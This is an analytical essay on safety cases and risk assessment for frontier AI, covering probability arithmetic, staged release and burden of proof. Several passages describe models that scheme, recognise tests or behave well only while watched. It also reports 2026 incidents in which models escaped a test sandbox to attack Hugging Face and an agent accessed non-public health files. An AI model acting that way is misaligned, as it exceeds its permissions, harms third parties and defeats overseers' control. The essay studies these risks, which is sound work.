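| 7 | 99.3% | 95% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 70% |
| 500 | 99.99% | 3% |

A decision-maker who regards disaster as 99 times as bad as success is good needs more than 95% confidence. In the earlier example, where the claim itself allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the required confidence was about 99.1%. With seven components, each would need about 99.87%. Some components are forecasts of human behaviour, such as whether executives would take a profitable product offline within a day, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of them.

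These figures measure confidence that the argument holds, not the probability that the system is safe. A system may be harmless even if its developer's argument is flawed. For example, a claim that the developer would shut the system down within seven days would be false if shutdown took eight, but the extra day might do no damage. The totals therefore tend to exaggerate the danger, especially for a long and detailed case, which can score worse than a vague one because it states more of its assumptions.

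Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, think the absolute totals mean little and recommend using them only to compare versions of an argument or to find where more work would help most. In one set of interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence in a safety case, and only one had a positive view. A regulator should not accept or reject a system because its safety case scores 94% or 96%, but the arithmetic is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to be 99% confident in a long chain of plausible steps.

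### Independent lines of argument

Barrett and colleagues note that their result applies to an argument that needs every component, and that several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence. Suppose a developer has two independent arguments, each sufficient to establish the claim. If the assessor has 95% confidence in each, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so the overall confidence is 99.75%. To reach 95% overall, the assessor needs only about 78% confidence in each argument. If each argument has seven components, the confidence needed in each component falls from 99.3% to about 96.4%, which is still demanding but no longer unrealistic.

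The gain disappears if both lines depend on the same assumption. In DeepMind's case, the model only had to lack one of two abilities, stealth or situational awareness. If an assessor were 90% confident that it lacked each one, and the two judgments were independent, they would be 99% confident that it lacked at least one. But both results matter only if a scheming model needs both abilities. If the assessor is 80% confident in that premise and has no other reason to think the model safe, their confidence that it is safe falls to 79%. A model that deliberately did badly in tests could also undermine both results.

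The same reasoning applies to evidence for a single claim. For a claim *C* and two pieces of evidence, *E*₁ and *E*₂, Assurance 2.0 uses the formula

P(*C* | *E*₁, *E*₂) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C*, *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence raises confidence in the claim. It is large if that evidence was likely given the claim but would otherwise have been surprising.

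Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that an agent is safe after one set of tests, and a safe agent has a 99% chance of passing a second set. If the second set closely resembles the first, an unsafe agent that passed the first would probably pass again, say 90% of the time. A second pass then raises confidence only to 90.8%. If the second set works so differently that such an agent would pass it only 10% of the time, a pass raises confidence to 98.9%. A developer that can afford either one test of a different kind or many more of the old kind should therefore choose the different one.

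### Language models as a panel of experts

The formulas need a probability for each component, and Barrett and colleagues tried getting these from a Delphi panel of language models only. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave them 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and asked each copy for a probability. If the answers varied too much (a standard deviation of 10 percentage points or more), the copies received a summary of the answers and tried again, for up to five rounds. The final estimate gave more weight to the copies that had changed their answers least.

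The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. Good calibration is a modest achievement on its own, since a forecaster who answers 40% to every question is perfectly calibrated if 40% of the events happen.

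The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyber misuse case would hold.

| Defeater | Estimated chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data would make the tests misleading | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may remain undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores may miss real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% |
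| Testers may choose biased tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Developers may not see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| The model may scheme and resist training | 19% |

If these estimates were right and the doubts were independent, the chance that none of them held would be about 1 in 3,700. But the case was only a template, and Barrett and colleagues expected further work to resolve most of the doubts. They suggested deciding which doubts to tackle first by considering how likely each is to hold, how much it would damage the argument, and how much effort it would take to resolve.

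The estimates barely changed when the researchers repeated the procedure ten times. They count this as an advantage over human panels, and it does let an outsider check that a developer hasn't invented the figures. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. The weighting has a similar fault, because it favors copies that don't change their estimates, whereas Cooke's method favors experts who are right about questions with known answers. A panel of different, more recent models, weighted by their past accuracy, would be a fairer test of the idea.

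### Safety during development

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, of the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without its most important feature, its use throughout a system's life. In older industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development, use what they learn from it to change what they build, and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly proposed writing the case once the model exists, and arguing that the model is safe because nobody has found it doing anything dangerous. The evidence that an aircraft is safe includes the work its engineers did to reduce its dangers at each stage of the design, as well as test results.

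A safety case that starts too late risks becoming what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision people have already made, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. Feakins and colleagues also object to a suggestion that evidence about a company's safety culture matters only for less capable systems. They expect it to matter more as the possible harm grows.

Their criticism is mostly right, though good design is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for aircraft, because nobody designs a model's behaviour part by part. A developer can follow careful procedures throughout training and still get a model that behaves badly. But early decisions affect what evidence will be available later. If a company chooses a design whose reasoning people cannot read, for example, no amount of work just before deployment will make it readable.

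OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, addresses an earlier stage, training. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody designed.

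According to the Chinese journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require documentation covering three technical areas. First, for training, developers should find and repair tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and track whether it changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. Second, they should secure the sandboxes in which models run and keep records that nobody can alter. Third, for monitoring, the training run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time.

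Some of the management rules address confirmation bias. After the training team writes its safety argument, another staff member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the argument, and any one of them can stop the run. The leaders responsible for the run are held accountable for the safety argument in their performance reviews. Auditors should get enough access to check the argument, and the company should have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery undermines the argument. After a serious incident, OpenAI should publish what it learned.

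Requiring a written dissent makes it harder for a reviewer to approve an argument without examining it. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for approving the work without proper scrutiny. OpenAI's rules are only early guidelines, though, and the company is reportedly still putting them into practice. Whoever writes the dissenting report works for OpenAI, as do the leaders with a veto, and they may lose money or standing if the company falls behind its rivals, so it matters a great deal whether the auditors come from outside.

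### Science that the method takes for granted

Starting earlier doesn't help if nobody knows what a good argument would look like. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) argues that anyone who applies established safety engineering to an advanced AI system soon runs into the same unsolved scientific questions that researchers study in agent foundations, a theoretical field concerned with what agents and goals are.

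Long begins with the system boundary. Engineers put the things they are responsible for, usually those they control, inside the boundary and treat everything else as the environment. They may overlook risks they should have dealt with if they draw it too narrowly, or have to answer for risks they can't control if they draw it too widely. They then specify the conditions in which the system should be safe, and usually assume people will use it as intended.

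A pump's system boundary is easy to draw and stays fixed. But the example agent might write a program that keeps running after the task ends, pass part of its work to another AI, or persuade a technician to do something. It isn't obvious whether the program, the other AI or the technician's action belongs to the system, and the agent can create more such cases while it works. Assuming intended use would exclude misuse, which is one of the main dangers of a general-purpose system.

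Engineers have often made up for an incomplete theory by adding generous safety margins. They built safe bridges, for instance, before they fully understood why metals crack. But a margin is useful only if engineers can measure how close a structure is to failing, and nobody can yet measure how close a model is to pursuing a harmful goal. Long's objection is therefore strongest for misalignment. It is much weaker against a safety case that depends on a verified filter, which blocks a forbidden command whatever the model's goals are.

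*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, makes a related argument against making deployment depend on safety cases. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects this would likely lead to "safetywashing", in which companies carry on as before but with official approval. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also doubts that companies will produce safety cases that provide high assurance.

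*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* gives a different reason to value them. Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from making researchers think more clearly, for instance about faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Researchers can get this benefit even if the case fails. The DeepMind review took about four person-months and identified a specific unsupported premise, which the company can now try to establish or replace.

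A strict rule could make Westover's prediction about auditors' behaviour less likely to come true. If an unresolved defeater blocks deployment, then the lack of any known way to make a compelling case is a reason to refuse, and auditors don't have to invent a standard for approval. They would have to reject the example agent, because its developer has no answer to the concern that the model may have recognised its tests.

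## Dangers nobody listed and errors in the argument

A rule that unresolved doubts block deployment works only for doubts that somebody has raised. It doesn't catch unknown unknowns, which are of two kinds. The first is a danger missing from the list. For example, a developer might study what the example agent could do to a hospital's computers, but not what happens after hospitals come to rely on the agent and lay off their night staff. The second is a mistake in the reasoning about a listed danger. Having someone else redo the work helps catch mistakes, but rechecking an analysis won't reveal dangers it left out. Bringing in people with other backgrounds helps find those.

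### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Allowing for the chance that it isn't, the probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and that the chance of harm would then be 1 in 100. The result is

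10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is ten thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The worst-case formula of Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, *x* + *y* − *xy*, is the special case in which harm is certain if the argument is wrong.

Very small claimed probabilities therefore mean little. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophes. The chance that somebody copied a formula wrongly is far greater than that.

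The formula also shows which risk limits a single argument can support. Suppose a safety case puts the example agent's yearly chance of severe harm at 1 in 1,000, but the chance would be 10% if the case were wrong. The agent still meets its 1% limit as long as the chance of a serious error in the case is below about 9%, which a careful team might achieve. For Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million, the chance of error would have to be below 1 in 10 million, even if the case put the risk at zero.

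### Mistakes in careful work

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often arguments fail. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is therefore optimistic for most arguments.

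Errors can enter through the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory left out heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 went wrong because of a faulty model. The designers predicted an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached 15 million. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. A longer list of dangers would not have helped, because an explosion larger than planned was already an obvious danger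 to consider. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as other cases where advance safety assessments were badly wrong.

A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, started running, physicists put the chance that it would convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the claimed risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here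 to observe it. They corrected the argument and got an even lower bound of 1 in a trillion.

One objection to the formula, that an error could just as well mean the risk is lower than claimed, holds for a moderate estimate but not for a claim of one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems equally likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. AI developers can't use that reply, because people have described plausible ways a highly capable system could do great harm.

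A better objection is that nobody knows what value to use for P(harm | unsound). An opponent of deployment can choose 10% and a supporter one in a million. The formula can't settle that dispute, but it does show that both sides need to argue about how likely harm would be if the developer were wrong.

### Theorems that lost their premise

On 26 October 2026, many arguments in computer science failed at once because they shared a premise that was refuted. The premise was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, which held that every method of solving a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes a time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had proved that if the hypothesis was true, many other problems had to be hard too. OpenAI then announced an AI-found method that refutes it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists some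 of the results that rested on the hypothesis. Each has its own valid proof, but all of them depended on the hypothesis to show that a problem is hard.

Experts had believed the hypothesis largely because many able people had failed to refute it. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written two years earlier that this was worth noting but was not mathematical evidence. He published those notes in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), which adds that two other widely believed assumptions about hard problems fell at about the same time. Twenty-seven years of failed attempts resemble a red-team exercise that finds nothing. They showed how hard the problem was for the people who tried, and then a new kind of searcher came along. Safeguards that have withstood only human attackers are likewise untested against a new kind of attacker.

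The practical damage was slight. Lance Fortnow points out on the same blog that a theorem's conclusion may still be true when its premise fails. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method does no better than trying every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. In terms of the formula, the argument was unsound, but the chance of harm given that it was unsound was close to zero. A developer whose premise fails has no reason to expect the same luck unless something other than the argument protects against harm from the system.

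### What each kind of evidence can catch

Statistical testing has the advantage of not needing a list of dangers. If the example agent disables a hospital by a route nobody imagined, the test still records a failure, as long as the judge recognises the result. But testing can catch only dangers that arise under test conditions, and often enough to show up in the sample.

| Kind of evidence | Protection against an unlisted danger | Warning of its own error |
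|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | None outside the specification, but a verified barrier also stops unforeseen attacks that have to pass through it | The checker rejects faulty steps, but accepts a wrong specification or world model |
| Statistical bound | Good for frequent harms that the judge recognises, whatever their cause | More failures in use than the bound allows, which may come too late |
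| Red-team failure rate | A curious tester may discover the danger, but a clean result shows little | One successful attack refutes the claim, while a weak team produces no warning |
| Expert probability estimate | Experts can add an allowance for surprises, which nobody can check | Almost none for rare events |
| Safety case | Only a side-claim that the list is complete | Written assumptions help reviewers to find errors, unless they share the author's blind spots |

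Red teams are best at finding a new danger before deployment, because they don't need to be told what to look for. If a danger stays undiscovered, a proof is best at limiting its effects, provided the harm has to pass through the verified part of the system. No method in the table would give a regulator a reliable numerical estimate of what has been missed.

Past experience could provide a rough estimate of how often safety arguments are wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing confidence in a verified safety system on how many similar systems, proved free of dangerous faults in the same way, turned out to be free of them. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. AI developers now produce many proofs and safety arguments, and could start keeping such a record with little effort.

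### Assumptions in common

Asking for all five kinds of evidence is a much weaker remedy if they all depend on the same premise. The same is true of separate lines of argument in a safety case. If each kind of evidence would be enough alone and has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If all five also depend on one premise with a 5% chance of being false, such as that the developer has correctly identified which outcomes count as severe harm, that chance rises to just over 5%.

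In practice, different kinds of evidence overlap a good deal. If the model can recognise tests, the statistical bound is too low, and the red team's success rate probably is too. Experts read both results before giving their probabilities, and the safety case cites all three. So a reviewer sees four favourable findings that may be one finding repeated. A proof about the filter on the agent's commands avoids this particular problem because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But it still depends on somebody's list of commands that can do harm, and the testers may have built their scenarios from the same list.

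More evidence of one kind can't remove a doubt about the method itself. Salako and Zhao show this for an assessor who starts with confidence *θ* that a system has no faults and doubt *φ* about whether each success in testing makes the next one likelier. However many clean tests follow, the confidence that the failure rate is below a very small bound can't be guaranteed to rise above about

*θ* / (*θ* + *φ*)

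With *θ* at 80% and *φ* at 10%, the ceiling is 89%. Littlewood and Strigini similarly observed that cheaper computing makes far more testing possible, but that the limit then becomes how far we can trust the test equipment and the software that judges the results.

Before treating two pieces of evidence as independent, a reviewer can look for one assumption that would undermine both if it were false. If such an assumption is easy to find, the next month's budget should go to checking it.

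### Margins and backup claims

If the Castle Bravo planners had cleared an area large enough for twice their highest predicted yield, they would have been ready for 16 million tonnes of TNT, slightly more than the bomb's actual yield. An AI developer can likewise leave a generous safety margin by adding safeguards well before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, or by giving an agent fewer permissions than the evidence seems to allow.

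Safety margins allow for errors in how large a measured quantity is, but they help much less when engineers have measured the wrong quantity. A developer gains nothing by demanding a measured failure rate ten times below the limit if the model behaves well only in tests.

Backup claims do more. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system with a claimed chance of accident of 10⁻⁷ per mission. If the claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the chance of an accident would then be 10⁻², the real figure is

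0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

Engineers often know other facts that would limit the danger if their main claim failed, but leave them out because they are unnecessary if the main claim is true. If those facts support a backup claim of 10⁻⁴, the total drops to about 10⁻⁵, a hundredfold improvement, with no change to the main claim or the confidence in it.

The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider addressed the fear that it might create black holes with a series of arguments, each covering the case in which the one before it fails. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would vanish at once. If they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge quickly, which physicists also think unlikely. If they did shed it quickly, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord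 and colleagues praise this design, but with the whole Earth at stake, they did not accept the report as the final word.

For the example agent, the equivalent is to ask what protects the hospital if the agent is hostile, and then what protects it if the filter also fails. The last safeguard might be paper records and staff who know how to use them.

### Release in stages

Early, limited use can reveal dangers that nobody had listed. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how far a record of operation without mishaps justifies wider use. Their example is driverless vehicles. An assessor starts with confidence *P* that the system has no dangerous faults and so would never cause a mishap. After a period without mishaps, the assessor wants to know the chance that *k* times as much further use will also be free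 of them.

The method again assumes the worst about whatever the assessor can't justify. The chance is at least the lowest value of

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*a*^(1+*k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*a*]

where *a* is the chance that a faulty system would have produced the clean record. A very bad system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one is unlikely to fail soon, so the worst case lies between them. If *P* is 92% and *k* is 5, it occurs when *a* is about 0.7, and the result is 95%.

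| Further use, as a multiple of the clean record | Starting confidence for 95% assurance | Starting confidence for 99% assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

For a small extension, the assessor can start with much less confidence than the assurance the extension provides. For a hundredfold extension, the record adds almost nothing, so the assessor must start with about as much confidence as that assurance.

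Suppose an assessor is 96% confident that the example agent has no fault capable of causing severe harm. After 3 million clean tasks, the developer can allow 3 million more with 99% assurance, compared with 30,000 for an assessor who starts out ignorant. The developer can then keep doubling the total, and after ten doublings the agent will have done most of a year's work. But 99% assurance at each stage doesn't mean 99% for the whole sequence. Only a faulty agent can fail, so the total risk can't exceed 4%, but it could come close to that, which would be above the agent's limit of 1% a year.

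A growing fleet also uses up its assurance faster. With *k* at 5, a year without mishaps supports another five years if the number of vehicles stays fixed, but only about 17 months if the manufacturer adds vehicles at a steady rate.

The argument is sound under the demanding conditions that Bishop and colleagues set. Neither the system nor its use may change between stages, unless the developer can show that the change was an improvement. One mishap destroys the confidence completely. The starting confidence also needs a justification. Bishop and colleagues consider a substantial chance of perfection plausible for a simple safety monitor but not, in general, for complex control functions that depend on machine learning. For an AI agent, the method therefore suits the verified filter much better than the model behind it.

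### Harm that cannot be undone

Suppose the example agent causes a repairable harm once in 1,000 tasks and nobody knows it. If it were fully released and a day passed before anyone reacted, it would cause 10,000 harms, compared with about one in a first stage of 1,000 tasks.

Suppose instead that the harm is irreversible and complete the first time it happens, as when an AI system permanently escapes human control. Full release makes this harm practically certain within the day, and the first stage makes it 63% likely. If the agent happens to get through the first stage without causing it, the developer takes this as encouragement and starts a larger stage. Staging therefore mostly postpones the harm, whereas in the previous case it reduced the damage by a factor of 10,000.

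The record may also be uninformative. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent would behave well while few hospitals use it and turn harmful once it has access to many. Such an agent would pass every small stage, just as a safe one would, so a longer clean record wouldn't lower the 5%. Tegmark and Bostrom's point about the collider also applies. If a failure would kill everyone, any assessor still alive will see a clean record, however likely failure was.

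Developers need to be confident that a system won't cause irreversible harm before they give it its first real task. A stage with 99% assurance may be reasonable when the worst outcome is a day without computers, but when the worst outcome is losing control of AI, the remaining 1% risk is a million times Russell's proposed yearly limit. A developer should have to show separately that nothing the system can reach during a stage would let it do permanent damage, and only then rely on the stage to reveal other problems.

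### What people had foreseen before OpenAI's incidents

Several incidents in 2026 can be checked against earlier lists of dangers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its model GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor could exploit software flaws. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that the immediate consequences were limited and that observers called the incident the first real instance of a loss-of-control scenario researchers had long worried about.

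So the danger was on the list, and there had been recent warnings. *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) describes how, in March, developers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba found a model connecting to an outside server without permission and trying to mine cryptocurrency. In early April, Anthropic's head of model safety received an email from a model under test saying that it was on the internet.

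OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards against misaligned behavior in models with high cyber ability. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog, the Midas Project, had complained that OpenAI deployed such a model without them. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Naming a danger evidently doesn't ensure agreement about what a company has promised to do about it.

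The danger seems to have received more attention than the setting in which it arose. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, before anyone had to decide whether to deploy the successor, so a standard that applies only at deployment would have come too late. If a model can reach the outside world from a test, the test is in effect a small deployment and needs some assurance of its own.

In an earlier breach, in June, an OpenAI agent doing routine work got into the Medicare Statistics Portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) adds that it was doing a health research task. People were already worried that agents might exceed their permissions, but an assessor who looked for this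 only in security exercises would have missed this case.

Both incidents look more like errors in the argument than missing dangers. The false premises were that the test environment would hold and that an agent with a harmless task would stay within bounds. This is mildly encouraging about how complete the lists are, but people most easily recognise harms they already have a name for, so an incident of a new kind might be recorded in somebody's logs without anyone having noticed it.

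### Noticing and withdrawing

Australians learned of the Medicare breach only in late September. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*), and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes delays within the government too. Staged release depends on a system's record, which is only as reliable as the reporting behind it. Anyone outside the company who in August counted the agents' ordinary research work as free of breaches would have been extending confidence that, under the rules of Bishop and colleagues, had ended in June.

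Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and went to the police before it knew the source. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source on 21 July. Five weeks later, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In September, OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets round security controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

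Monitoring is most useful when it tests the safety argument as well as detecting disasters. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk estimate also predicts the right number of smaller, more common mishaps. Suppose the safety case for the example agent assumes the agent tries to exceed its permissions about once a day. Fifty attempts on the first day would show the argument is wrong, even if the filter blocked them all and nobody got hurt.

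The developer then has to be able to act on the warning. The example agent does about 900 million tasks in three months and about 400,000 in an hour, so the damage depends largely on the time between the first sign and the shutdown. OpenAI could quickly pause the model that posted its results to a public code repository, because only OpenAI's staff were using it. Withdrawing an agent that hundreds of hospitals depend on is harder, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. Although a developer can't test whether its list of dangers is complete, it can test its ability to withdraw an agent by switching it off for an afternoon, with warning, and seeing whether the hospitals keep running.

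## Who should bear the burden of proof

People deciding whether to deploy a highly capable AI system will usually have to act on inconclusive evidence. Such evidence blocks deployment if the burden of proof lies with the developer, but allows it if the burden lies with those who object.

### When the burden matters

The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which sets how convincing the evidence must be. If the standard is 95% and the burden is on the developer, the system can be deployed only if there is at least 95% confidence that it is safe. If the burden is on the objectors, the system can be deployed unless there is at least 95% confidence that it is unsafe.

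| Confidence that the system is safe | Developer must prove safety | Objectors must prove danger |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Refused | Refused |
| 20% | Refused | Allowed |
| 90% | Refused | Allowed |
| 97% | Allowed | Allowed |

If the standard of proof is 95%, the burden of proof alone decides the outcome whenever the probability that the system is safe is between 5% and 95%. With a standard of 50%, the burden would matter only if that probability were exactly 50%. The stricter the standard, the more the outcome depends on who has to meet it.

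Civil courts in Britain and America generally use a standard close to the 50% one, under which the claimant wins by showing that a claim is more likely true than not. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and that ten-to-one ratio implies a standard of about 91% under the *L*/(*L* + *B*) rule.

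The burden of proof matters because assessors seldom have an exact probability to compare with that rule's threshold. Those reviewing the example agent might only be able to place their confidence in its safety between 60% and 99.5%, depending on which starting beliefs they use. A 99% threshold falls within that range, so whichever side bears the burden of proof loses by default.

### Proof before sale and proof after injury

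American drug law has used both defaults. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market by repeatedly sending the application back as incomplete. In 1962 Congress reversed the default by requiring FDA approval before any new drug could be sold, and it required the maker to show that the drug was effective as well as safe.

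For most other products, the law applies only after somebody gets hurt. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to show that the maker was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that following common practice is not a complete defence in American courts. In a 1932 case, the court held that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell below the required standard of care, even though most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo the boat lost. An AI developer that tests only as much as its rivals do could lose in the same way.

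Requiring proof only after an injury works well for tugboats, but it can fail for highly capable AI systems. A hospital whose computers fail may never learn that an AI agent was responsible, and the developer owns the logs that would show it. A large enough disaster may also leave too little money to compensate the victims, or nobody left to sue.

### The case for burdening developers

*Affirmative safety*, by Wasil and co-authors, proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show a regulator that their activities keep each major risk below a limit the regulator has set. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. The paper takes this principle from older industries and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman argued that this did not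 guarantee that the next flight would be safe, because nobody fully understood the damage.

*Affirmative safety* describes evidence that a regulator could ask for about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training. In one suggested test, the developer receives perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when they infer that somebody is watching. All the models answer the test inputs identically, so the developer has to examine their internals to find the deceptive ones. Passing would show that the developer's tools can detect at least some kinds of hidden misbehaviour. The developer would also have to show that it protects its models from theft, has a sound safety culture and can respond quickly to an emergency.

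There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They know more about their systems than anyone else, and they choose whether to create the risk. They also collect the profits, while much of any harm would fall on other people. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argues that an industry in this position will take too many risks unless the law makes it bear them.

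Who bears the burden also affects how much evidence is produced. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a flaw that would delay release. If objectors bear the burden, the developer gains by skipping the test, because it saves the money and avoids producing evidence they could use. If the developer bears the burden, the missing result counts against it. This seems the strongest reason to put the burden on the developer, because it holds even if the developer starts out no better informed than its critics.

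Some proposals would apply the burden earlier, at the development stage. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer provides affirmative evidence of safety. At a minimum, it calls for governments to require compelling evidence that a system will not deceive people of its own accord.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that nobody can yet prove a general-purpose system safe, so requiring proof before deployment amounts to a ban. Such a rule makes sense where engineers know how to build a safe version of something and the regulator wants to be sure that a company has done so. Where no method exists, even the safest model would be refused, so a refusal gives no information about how safe a model is.

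Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, adds that people may be able to control a system they don't fully understand. Nobody can predict with certainty how aircraft, medicines or financial markets will behave either, yet societies use them because people can assess, limit and monitor the risks.

Delay can also harm people. Critics of the FDA complain that it is too cautious, and that it approved the first Covid-19 vaccine later than Britain did. People who die waiting for a treatment are harder to identify than people killed by a bad drug, so a regulator that wants to avoid blame will tend to wait too long. Aviation regulators face less of this criticism, probably because extra caution about aircraft mostly costs money. Holding back an AI system could lead to deaths if it designs medicines, but not if it writes advertisements.

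A strict rule may also give careless developers an advantage. If it binds only developers in one country, or only those that take it seriously, the rest can carry on and perhaps build the most powerful systems first. Developers that try to solve this by slowing down together risk being sued. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports on a lawsuit in which AI users from two states argue that four leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, broke competition law when they publicly agreed to slow down.

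The first objection is about the standard of proof rather than who bears the burden. A developer can bear the burden of showing that a system is probably safe for a narrow use, and for a use like drafting greeting cards, it could do so in an afternoon. The objection about delay likewise supports a lower standard where the benefits are large and the possible harm is small. Neither objection is a reason to make the public prove that a system is dangerous. The objection about careless rivals does apply to who bears the burden, but mainly when companies take it on voluntarily. A law that binds every company in a market puts none of them at a disadvantage there, though it can't reach developers abroad.

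### Precaution on both sides

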